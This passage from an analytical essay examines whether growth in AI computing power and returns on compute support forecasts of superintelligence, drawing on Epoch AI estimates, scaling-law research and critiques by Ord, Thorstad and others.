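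Kurzweil's best prediction in 2001 was that computers would learn to read by the 2010s, and that people would then have them read all of the world's literature. He deserves some credit for this, since it is close to how developers now train language models, but the prediction had nothing to do with counting synapses. In the same essay, he called copying the design of the brain the most compelling way to get the software, and language models did not come from brain scans.

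## How much further computing power for AI can grow

The compute that developers use to train their largest AI models has grown much faster than chips have improved. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimates that this compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. For language models alone, Epoch AI finds that it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 25 times as much as GPT-4. Computing performance per dollar has risen by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.4 a year. Developers made up most of the difference by spending more, so premise 1 depends heavily on how long they can keep increasing their spending.

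### Why most of the growth is spending

A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, using faster chips or running them for longer. Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to each of these for frontier models (the most advanced of their time) developed after 2018. It estimated that using more chips contributed the most to the growth in compute, followed by longer runs, which contributed about a third, and then faster chips. Developers may also have kept their chips slightly busier, but Epoch AI left this out because it had data for only 22 models.

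The cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power used in training has grown about 4.5-fold. Because growth factors multiply, each factor's share of the growth is calculated from logarithms. By this measure, higher spending accounts for about 60 per cent of the growth in training compute. Cheaper computation accounts for a little over 20 per cent, since the amount of computation a dollar buys has grown about 1.4-fold a year. The rest probably comes from changes such as lower-precision arithmetic.

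If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it increases tenfold in about a year and a half. If spending stopped growing and only price-performance improved, at 1.4-fold a year, the same increase would take about seven years. Compute would still grow exponentially, as premise 1 requires, but it would reach any given level much later. Someone who thinks superintelligence needs a thousand times the compute of today's largest models would expect that much compute in about five years at the first rate and about twenty at the second.

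### The estimate for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI studied how large a training run would be technically feasible by 2030. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 used. Epoch AI also estimated, separately for each of several constraints, the largest run that the constraint would allow.

| Constraint | What one run could use by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
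|---|---|---|
| Power, on one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, across many sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delay | at most nine months of running time | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

(The H100 is a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and analysts convert other AI chips into H100-equivalents. A token is a word or part of a word.)

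Epoch AI concluded that the trend could continue to 2030, and that power is the constraint most likely to stop it, followed by chips. The ranges for power and data extend well below 2 × 10^29, so describing the result as "likely" seems fair, but "very likely", which Epoch AI uses at one point, seems too strong. A tenfold shortfall would mean a delay of only about a year and a half if growth otherwise stayed on trend. The estimate does not address whether anyone would pay for such a training run, which would need a cluster of chips costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

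### Electric power

Epoch AI calculated the power requirement by scaling up a known training run. Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 405B for 72 days on 16,000 H100s, using about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needs up to 1,700 watts, so the run needed 27 megawatts. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger.
2. By 2030, chips should do about four times as much calculation per unit of energy.
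3. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the calculation per unit of energy again.
4. A run that lasts three times as long needs a third as much power at any moment.
5. Together these savings come to a factor of 24, so the run needs about 200 times as much power as Meta's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

Six gigawatts is little compared with the 477 gigawatts that American power stations generate on average, but it is enormous for a single customer, since even an aluminium smelter needs only about one gigawatt. Companies can build a gas or solar plant in under two years, but a new transmission line takes about ten, and new power stations in the United States wait about five years for a connection to the grid. Money is less of an obstacle, because even if AI developers paid for all the new power plants themselves, by 2030 this would add only about 40 per cent to the cost of their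 chips.

To estimate the power supply, Epoch AI assumed that American data centres would have 90 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and that uses other than AI would take 60. Of the remaining 30, the best-supplied company might put about a quarter, or 8 gigawatts, into one training run.

Developers now seem to be ahead of these assumptions. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's data-centre capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts, and the company expects more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. If that happens, a 6-gigawatt run would use just over half of one company's capacity, three years earlier than assumed. OpenAI's forecast may prove too optimistic, but companies have already built very large sites. Amazon runs one for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, that has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and cost $35 billion, according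 to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. By July 2026, AI worldwide was drawing tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI compares to New York State's consumption.

### Chips and memory

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. In 2024 Epoch AI found that TSMC had plenty of capacity to make processors, but that high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two, were in short supply. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could get a fifth of the supply, manufacturers would have to make about 100 million in total, compared with the 1.5 to 2 million H100s that analysts expected Nvidia to ship in 2024.

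Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the total sold also grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million in late 2027. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

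Some of this growth came from switching production capacity to AI chips from other products, which cannot continue indefinitely. In 2024, H100s needed only about 5 per cent of the TSMC capacity suitable for them, which left plenty to switch. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) cites an analyst's forecast that AI will use more than half of the world's production of DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory, in 2026 and 69 per cent in 2027. If that is right, taking all the remaining production after 2027 would give AI only 45 per cent more memory. Any further growth would have to come from new factories or from chips that need less memory. The shortage has already raised the price of laptops and phones, and the hourly price of renting an AI chip has risen by about 30 per cent this year.

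A developer short of chips must also divide them between training new models and running existing ones for customers. Epoch AI gives a reason to expect that neither use will crowd out the other. Training a model with ten times more compute improves its answers roughly as much as running it with ten times more compute. A developer that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for running the model could therefore get equally good answers by using 10 for each, for a total of 20 units instead of 101.

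### Training data

Bigger models need more text to learn from. A common rule of thumb, named after DeepMind's model Chinchilla, is that developers should use about 20 tokens of text for each of the model's parameters. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a run on D tokens takes

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 D².

Training compute grows with the square of the data, so a tenfold increase in compute requires only about three times as much text. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, 30 times more than the largest training sets it knew of in 2024. By the formula, training on all of it would take about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens, more than the indexed web contains.

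Epoch AI thinks images and video could add roughly another 400 trillion tokens, though nobody knows how much a model learns about reasoning from videos. Developers can also train on the same text several times.

The most promising source of more training data is synthetic data, meaning text that AI systems write for other systems to learn from. Epoch AI roughly estimates that producing enough good synthetic text for a training run would take about as much compute as the run itself. This would double the total compute needed, delaying the run by less than six months if compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In other fields, a model may copy the mistakes of earlier models and get worse.

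Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that developers could run out of public text before 2027, but still expected other kinds of data to last until 2030. By then developers were training models to reason by having them attempt problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek's model R1 produced trillions of tokens of practice material this way from only tens of millions of human-written tokens. This makes data a less likely obstacle than it seemed in 2024, at least in subjects where answers are easy to check.

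### Delay inside a training run

A training run consists of many steps that have to happen in order. In each step, the model processes a batch of text and its parameters change slightly before the next batch begins. More chips can process a larger batch at once, but beyond a certain size, making the batch larger adds little to what the model learns in each step. Beyond that size, a larger run needs more steps, and each step takes at least as long as signals need to pass through every layer of the model and back.

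Epoch AI considers an extreme case, in which data centres across the United States, linked by an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, train one model. Light takes 55 milliseconds to travel round the loop, and the sites need two trips round it to agree on each change to the parameters. A 300-day run therefore allows about 240 million steps. With 60 million tokens in each batch, the model could train on about 10^16 tokens, enough for a run of 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

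Communication delays between the chips inside a data centre matter more. Epoch AI estimates that they would limit training runs to between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP unless engineers rearrange the networks or find a way to use larger batches. That limit is 15 to 500 times the size of the run projected for 2030, but if runs kept growing 4.5 times a year, they would reach it two to four years later.

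### How long a run can last

Developers can make up for a shortage of chips by running them for longer, but if a run takes too long, a competitor who starts later with better chips and software will finish first or produce a better model. Epoch AI uses a simple model of this trade-off. Its basic idea is that a developer with a fixed release date must start a run of L years that much earlier, using the technology of that time. If the value of a day of training grows at a continuous rate g per year, the value of the run is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g. If chips, software and budgets together improve tenfold a year, g is 2.3 and the best run lasts about five months.

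Leading developers' training runs already last two or three months, which leaves little room to lengthen them. Epoch AI expects this could slow compute growth after 2027. Without the third of that growth that came from longer runs, compute would grow about 2.7 times a year instead of 4.5, and a tenfold increase would take 2.3 years. Developers could compensate by buying more chips. According to the formula, longer runs would also become worthwhile if progress slowed, because developers would gain less by waiting. If the amount a day of training achieves grew only 1.4-fold a year, the best run would last three years.

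### Construction times and investors' caution

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute growth would soon slow because larger projects take longer to build, with each tenfold increase in investment adding about a year. A developer can rent a few hundred chips almost at once, but buying up to a billion dollars' worth takes about half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a $10 billion to $30 billion site with its own power station takes two to three. An investment of $300 billion would probably need new chip factories, which take four or five years to build.

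Investors don't know what AI will earn, so they are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in computing power all at once. They will prefer to pay for a tenfold increase, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide about the next. The longer each round of building takes, the longer they have to wait for this information. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and its spending was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth in about 2030, but Epoch AI thought that longer construction times would delay this to about 2035.

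The five-year delay is less well supported than the general argument. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, so adding a year for each gives a delay of under two years. The later date depends on how the delays accumulate. Construction times can also shrink when builders hurry. xAI built its first Colossus data centre, with 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, which would normally have taken one to two years.

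A year later, spending by the leading developers has sped up instead. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The argument could still hold, because the longest construction times apply to investments several times larger than any developer has yet made.

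### Why growth may slow after about 2028

Epoch AI expected training compute to keep growing four to five times a year until 2030. Its projected run of about 10^29 FLOP would need roughly 10 gigawatts of power and about $200 billion worth of hardware. According to the report, training runs were growing 4.5-fold a year, but the world's total stock of AI computing power only 2.3-fold. Runs could outpace the stock because the largest used only about 2.5 per cent of it. If a single run can use at most about a quarter of the stock, as Epoch AI assumed in 2024, that share can grow only another tenfold. At these rates it would reach the limit in about three and a half years, in early 2029, and runs could then grow only as fast as the stock.

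Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach around 80 per cent within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply.

Investment in AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. According to Epoch AI, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to draw on savings or raise money from outside. For total compute to grow fourfold a year, investment would have to more than double every year, even with better chips. If investment only doubled each year from $1 trillion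 in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030 and $32 trillion in 2032, which is roughly what the world now invests in everything from housing to railways.

Computing power for AI will keep growing even if spending stops growing. A constant budget buys 1.3 to 1.4 times more computing power each year than the year before, and each year's chips add to those already running. Growth of 4.5 times a year multiplies training compute by about 8,000 from 2022 to 2028, but at 1.4 times a year, another increase of that size would take until about 2055.

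Those who expect fast growth to continue reply that budgets can still grow much larger. Workers around the world earn about $60 trillion a year, and Epoch AI points out that investing trillions would make sense if AI could do even part of their work. Revenue has been growing fast enough to encourage investors. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The reply is serious, but it makes premise 1 depend on premise 2, because investors will pay for the compute of the 2030s only if the compute of the late 2020s produces systems that earn enough.

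Training one model in several places at once helps with power, because no single site has to supply all of it. Google reportedly trained its Gemini Ultra model this way, and Epoch AI expects the necessary data links to be cheap compared with the chips. But this doesn't increase the supply of chips or the money available to buy them. Better chips would help with every constraint except data, but the calculation above already includes improvement at the usual rate. Nvidia's B100, which came a year and a half after the H100, had about 1.7 times the performance for a similar price, equivalent to a 1.4-fold improvement each year. A slowdown around 2029 therefore seems likely unless AI earns enough to justify investment on a scale no industry has ever attracted.

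### Physical limits

Physics sets limits on computing too, but they are much further away. The minimum energy for erasing a bit, which Carlsmith used to set a limit for the brain, also applies to chips. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that this minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. An H100 uses 700 watts to do about 10^15 operations per second, or 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation, enough to erase more than 200 million bits at Landauer's limit. If an operation has to erase about a thousand bits, chips could still become over 200,000 times more efficient. At the recent rate of improvement, 1.28 times a year, that would take about fifty years. In theory, a computer that never erased anything could avoid the limit.

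In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how fast a computer could run if the laws of physics were the only limit. A computer's maximum speed depends on its energy, and a kilogram of matter converted entirely to energy could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. This is 5 × 10^35 times faster than an H100, and reaching it would take about 240 years if speed increased by a factor of 1.4 each year. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, which would be hotter than the centre of the sun.

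Present chip technology has a much nearer limit. Its transistors waste energy by leaking current and by charging the wires between them. According to Epoch AI, a 2023 analysis by Anson Ho and colleagues shows that chips can still become at least fifty times as energy-efficient. At the rate of 1.28 times a year, a fiftyfold improvement would take about sixteen years, though engineers may run into trouble sooner.

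Landauer's and Lloyd's limits therefore don't support the claim that compute will run out before superintelligence arrives. They also give little support to the claim that superintelligence will arrive, because they don't show who will pay for the chips or supply the electricity. The power needed for the largest training runs has been growing 2.1-fold a year, even though chips have become more efficient. If that trend continued from 10 gigawatts in 2030, it would reach 3,000 gigawatts, roughly the world's average electricity use, before the end of 2038.

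## How much capability additional computing power buys

Premise 2 of the hardware argument is that more compute, with better software, yields more capability. Hardly anyone now denies that more compute helps, but people disagree about how much. The amount matters because a developer who needs a thousand times the compute for each small improvement will run out of chips and money long before reaching superintelligence.

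### Scaling laws

Researchers can measure the return on compute most precisely for a language model's *loss*, its average error in predicting text. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, averaged over a large sample of text. A loss of 3 is equivalent to spreading probability evenly over about 20 tokens, including the correct one, and a loss of 6 is equivalent to spreading it over about 400.

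*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published in 2020 by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, reported that loss falls smoothly as developers increase compute, data and model size. Loss was proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute. This power law is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. The exponent is so small that ten times more compute cuts the loss by only 11 per cent.

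Kaplan's team also recommended that a developer with ten times more compute train a model about five times larger, which left little of the increase for additional text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and found that model size and training text should instead grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 for ten times more compute. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and gave it four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and traced the disagreement to details of the experiments, such as which parameters Kaplan's team had counted.

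Developers no longer follow Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter very closely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they train small models on far more text than the rule specifies because small models are cheaper to run.

Researchers have also changed the formula itself. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so the loss cannot fall to zero, and later versions of the law add a floor:

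L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α).

Here L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to their data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the formula as a local empirical model, since different experiments give different slopes. The formula can still predict well: according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), OpenAI fitted such a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and correctly predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of computer code.

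### What it takes to halve the error

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that people have drawn the wrong lesson from these laws, because the famous straight lines describe very poor returns. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, halving the loss takes 2^20 times as much compute, or about a million times. Kaplan's graph shows this, with the loss falling from 6 to 3 as compute rises a millionfold. Computer scientists usually regard a problem as intractable if the resources it needs grow this fast, and Ord says that steeply rising resource needs are typical of brute force. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach each level of loss, but he sees no sign that they have changed the exponent.

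Developers would need about nine years to increase compute another millionfold at the recent growth rate of 4.5-fold a year. They would need about forty years if their budgets stayed constant, since the amount of compute a fixed budget buys grows 1.4-fold a year.

The millionfold figure depends on counting the part of the loss that no model can remove. Hoffmann's team estimated that part at 1.69, and their formula puts Chinchilla's total loss at about 1.94. No amount of compute would therefore halve Chinchilla's loss, so Ord is right that the later law makes the returns on total loss look even worse. But the removable part, about 0.25, shrinks much faster. Halving it takes about 90 times more compute by Hoffmann's formula, though *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which refitted the formula to data partly reconstructed from the original paper, gives a figure closer to 50. If compute grew 4.5-fold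 a year, either increase would take about three years.

Neither figure measures how much more useful a model becomes. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much training compute as the model before. By Kaplan's law, a 70-fold increase lowers the loss by only about a fifth, yet Ord himself describes both steps as very noticeable improvements. A small reduction in average error can hide large gains, because most tokens are easy to predict and the remaining errors may concern the difficult parts, such as the last line of a proof. Lower loss is therefore good evidence that more compute has an effect, but a poor guide to how much more capable the model becomes.

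### Chess, weather and oil exploration

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by measuring performance on a task that people care about. The computer scientist Edward Felten did so for chess in a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Elo ratings predict the results of chess games, so a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 per cent. The ratings of the best chess programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, although computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms had both grown exponentially.

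Felten then asked whether designing intelligent machines might be like chess. Suppose a machine's skill as a designer grows only as the logarithm of its intelligence, I. Then intelligence increases at a rate proportional to log I, and after a time T it has grown roughly as T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth, so Good's intelligence explosion would not happen. Felten found such diminishing returns very plausible but said nobody could know for sure.

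*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), by Neil Thompson and colleagues, looks for the same pattern in a wider set of tasks. It covers chess and Go, as well as weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, which matter more economically. Earlier studies had mostly measured spending on information technology. Thompson's team instead collected figures for the computing power used for each task over the years, and estimated that it explained from about half to over 90 per cent of the improvement in results, depending on the task. Since 1990 this computing power had grown by between 38 and 145 per cent a year, doubling about every two years in the slowest case and every nine months in the fastest, while the results improved roughly in a straight line.

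The study attributes to computing power the gains from algorithm changes that people made in order to use it, so the return on hardware alone may be even lower.

Linear improvement is still enough to pass the human level, which is all that Premise 2 requires. Chess programs improved steadily, and they kept improving after Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed amount of skill, then exponential growth in compute adds a fixed amount every year, and the machine eventually passes any fixed standard.

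The linear results make premise 2 much more dependent on premise 1. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a test score, 4.5-fold annual growth in compute raises the score by 6.5 points a year, while 1.4-fold growth raises it by only 1.5. A slowdown around 2029, which limits on money and chips make likely, would therefore slow whatever progress comes from hardware by a factor of more than four.

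### The argument from transistor counts

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses Thompson's results in *Against the singularity hypothesis* to argue that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it. He also compares one of the best chips of 1972, which had 3,500 transistors, with one of the best of 2022, which had 114 billion. If intelligence had grown in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years.

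Thorstad expects many readers to find this claim absurd. If they reject it, he says, they should conclude that exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow faster than exponentially. Anyone who accepts the claim must explain what "intelligence" means here, and why intelligence in that sense would give a machine the extraordinary powers attributed to superintelligence. He also invites his opponents to name a measure of performance that has risen exponentially, and says nobody has yet offered a plausible one.

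Slow returns on hardware are a good objection to the simplest form of the hardware argument, but Kurzweil had already granted that hardware is not enough. Thorstad is also arguing mainly against premise 4, the claim that growth continues fast and far beyond the human level. Slow returns make a burst of growth less likely, but they don't put an upper limit on what machines can do.

Computer hardware has improved by a factor of 33 million since 1972, which is about 25 doublings. If each doubling adds one unit of intelligence, computers have gained 25 units, which doesn't sound absurd. If intelligence grows as the square root of hardware, they have become about 5,700 times more intelligent. To choose between these descriptions, we would need to know what it means for one machine to be twice as intelligent as another.

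### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that nobody knows how much capability additional computing power adds. People disagree about what intelligence is. The AI researcher François Chollet, for instance, defines it as how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than how many it has. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, the ranking would not show how large the gaps between them are.

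Chess is Ord's main example. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, strength, defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Suppose, in round numbers, that a program gains 40 points a year for thirty years. Its rating rises in a straight line by 1,200 points, while its odds against any fixed opponent double every three years and end up a thousand times better. It is therefore equally true that chess programs improve linearly, measured by rating, and exponentially, measured by strength.

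The same freedom exists in measuring reliability. If a machine's error rate falls from one step in 100 to one in 10,000, the average number of steps between mistakes rises a hundredfold, while the share of correct steps rises by less than one percentage point, from 99 to 99.99 per cent. Ord notes that a popular measure of AI progress, the *time horizon*, behaves a little like the number of steps between mistakes. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports each model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time a skilled human takes. A model's time horizon could go to infinity if the model merely became perfectly reliable at one kind of task.

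This weakens Thorstad's case, because his generalisation that exponential hardware has brought "at best" linear gains depends on the scales researchers happened to use. Chess strength is an exponential measure of the kind he asked for, and a natural one, since it describes how often a player wins.

People who expect superintelligence cannot cite exponential progress in AI capability as a fact about the world either, because the same progress would be linear on a different scale. Even on the more generous scale, chess strength grows more slowly than computing power. If computing power doubles every eighteen months for thirty years, it grows a millionfold, while the program in the example becomes only a thousand times stronger, which is the square root of the growth in computing power.

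Some facts about capability are the same on every scale, and arguments about superintelligence should use them where possible. Whether a program beats the world champion doesn't depend on how capability is measured, and neither does the amount of compute it needs to do so. Ord adds that taking the logarithm of a measure can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but it cannot turn growth that reaches infinity in a finite time into growth that never does. Money is another common standard, because a developer can compare what a model costs with what a person charges for the same work.

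### Larger models, reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Ord's essays on scaling mostly make this last kind of comparison. They cover three ways developers have turned compute into capability since 2018.

The first was *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. It produced GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, but Ord told the podcast 80,000 Hours that its results then began to disappoint. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, but the company released it quietly in early 2025 and soon announced plans to withdraw it. Ord acknowledges that some people found the model impressive and that a change in the trend is hard to measure.

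Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 did better on most tests. This suggests that training compute is an unreliable measure of capability. It is weaker evidence that scaling had stopped working, because OpenAI had found a way to improve a smaller model with less compute, and Epoch AI expected later models to use more compute again.

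The cheaper way to improve models was *reinforcement learning* on problems with checkable answers, which strengthens whatever led the model to correct solutions. Models trained this way also learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so developers can improve the results further by letting them write more. This uses inference compute rather than training compute.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated the returns on more thinking and more reinforcement learning from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American secondary-school students. With 100 times more thinking, the score rose from about 20 to 80 per cent. With 100 times more reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33 to 66 per cent. The second line is half as steep, so going from 20 to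 80 per cent would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's graph for its next model, o3, has a similar slope.

To compare these with pretraining, Ord used two earlier studies, which suggest that a model needs about 1,000 times more thinking to match the benefit of 100 times more training.

| Use of compute | Increase worth one GPT generation | When the developer pays |
|---|---|---|
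| Pretraining | 100 times | once |
| Longer thinking | 1,000 times | at every use |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000,000 times | once |

Reinforcement learning is slow because the model may write thousands of tokens before getting any feedback on its answer, whereas in pretraining it gets a correction at every token. Developers could still scale it up at little extra cost at first, because they had spent almost nothing on it. When reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by only about 9%. Once the two costs are equal, as they seem to have been for Grok 4 in 2025, judging by xAI's own chart, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Another millionfold increase would need five new data centres for every chip in the one that trained Grok 4, and five years of the world's electricity.

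If Ord is right, developers who want better results will mostly have to pay for longer thinking. In his extreme example, an early version of o3 wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve one visual puzzle that his ten-year-old could do in a few minutes. A system that developers had hoped to run for a dollar an hour might cost $10,000 an hour when it first appears. In 2026 he said he expected an appreciable slowdown, but only from 2027, because developers still had perhaps two tenfold increases in reinforcement learning left and new data centres were opening.

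Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that much of the gain comes from longer thinking, but doubts the estimate for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's original graphs had few data points and no numbers on the compute axis. In a separate, much smaller experiment, an improved reinforcement learning method more than doubled the slope. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it cost so little.

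There is another reason to doubt the millionfold figure. Ord's calculation assumes that ten times more thinking helps less than ten times more pretraining, but in his interview he treats the two as equally beneficial. If they are, a gain equal to one GPT generation takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning instead of a million. That would still be far too expensive, so his conclusion that cheap gains are ending holds, but the millionfold figure is little better than a guess.

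### The rising cost of AI agents

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program. METR has found that the length of the tasks they can do has grown exponentially. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* asked in December 2025 whether this progress was affordable. Over seven years, the largest models had grown 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they wrote for each task about 100,000-fold.

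He defined an agent's hourly cost as the price of attempting a task at its time horizon, divided by the hours a human would need. He estimated this for several models from a METR graph. Each model has a task length at which its hourly cost is lowest, and beyond that point, doubling the task length more than doubles the cost of the task.

- A human software engineer costs about $120 an hour at any length of task.
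- Grok 4 costs 40 cents an hour at its cheapest point and $13 where its performance begins to level off.
- GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on tasks of 45 minutes, but $120 an hour on tasks of two hours.
- o3 costs $40 an hour at best and $350 an hour on the longest tasks it can do, and it fails at half of those.

Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, so Ord concluded that part of METR's trend came from spending that could not continue. He calls the evidence moderate, which seems generous because he had only a handful of models, the correlation was weak, and the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates that may have been several times too high.

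Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that longer tasks also cost more when humans do them, so rising costs per task are not a concern if they remain the same fraction of the human price. The post suggests that most of the progress in 2025 probably fit this pattern, but its graphs use invented data to illustrate the idea. Ord's hourly cost already divides by human time, so he and Redwood agree on the measure and disagree only about how it has changed.

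### Falling prices and thresholds of usefulness

Ord looked only at models that were the best available when they came out. The price of any given level of performance falls quickly afterwards. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, but the total price still fell by a factor of about three in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that such prices generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year.

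At that rate, o3's cost in Ord's most expensive case would fall from $350 an hour to $12, a tenth of the engineer's wage, in one and a half to two years. The high price of reasoning would then delay the practical use of a new capability but not prevent it. Ord does not really dispute this, and expects that how fast prices fall, rather than when a developer finishes a model, will determine when a new capability affects society.

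The trend may be less impressive than it looks. Developers get part of the saving by training small models to imitate large ones, and such models tend to do better on benchmarks than on unfamiliar work. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compiled what it describes as the largest set of benchmark prices so far. It also found that the price of a given score had fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the progress in top scores had come from more expensive models. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects a chip shortage to raise the price of the best models for a while. It predicts that ordinary users will move to smaller models, which will soon match today's best.

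Another reply to Ord is that a small technical gain can justify a great deal of compute if it takes a model past a threshold of usefulness. Suppose that an agent must complete 100 steps in a row without a mistake. If it gets 99 per cent of steps right, it finishes the job 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent it finishes 90 per cent of the time, and a company that had no use for the first agent may want the second. *The Scaling Paradox* concedes that revenue may grow much faster than technical measures of quality, and could then pay for the next round of training. The jump in Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 suggests that something like this was happening. But it doesn't show that the next threshold is within reach, and a model that falls just short of one may bring in very little.

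Results since Ord's cost estimates have not shown the slowdown he predicted, though he did not expect one before 2027. GPT-5's time horizon was about two hours in 2025. By the summer of 2026 the best models had reached the end of METR's scale, whose longest tasks take a human 16 hours. Ord described the growth as exponential or perhaps faster. He had warned that a test which ignores cost might miss such a slowdown, so hourly costs for the newest agents would be better evidence.

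The fall in prices supports premise 2, but mainly the part about better software. Chips provide about 1.4 times more computation per dollar each year. If the price of a given level of performance falls at least fivefold a year, hardware accounts for only about a fifth of the improvement on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest has to come from better models and more efficient ways of running them.

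## Software progress and its dependence on hardware

Such rapid progress in software would have surprised many earlier critics of the hardware argument. They accepted that chips would keep getting faster but doubted that software would improve along with them, as premise 2 requires.

### Lanier's slow laptop

In *One Half a Manifesto*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) described a "reverse Moore's Law" in which programs became slower and more bloated as processors became faster. In 1990, his laptop took about an hour to index his files. Ten years later, the indexing had to run overnight on a far faster laptop.

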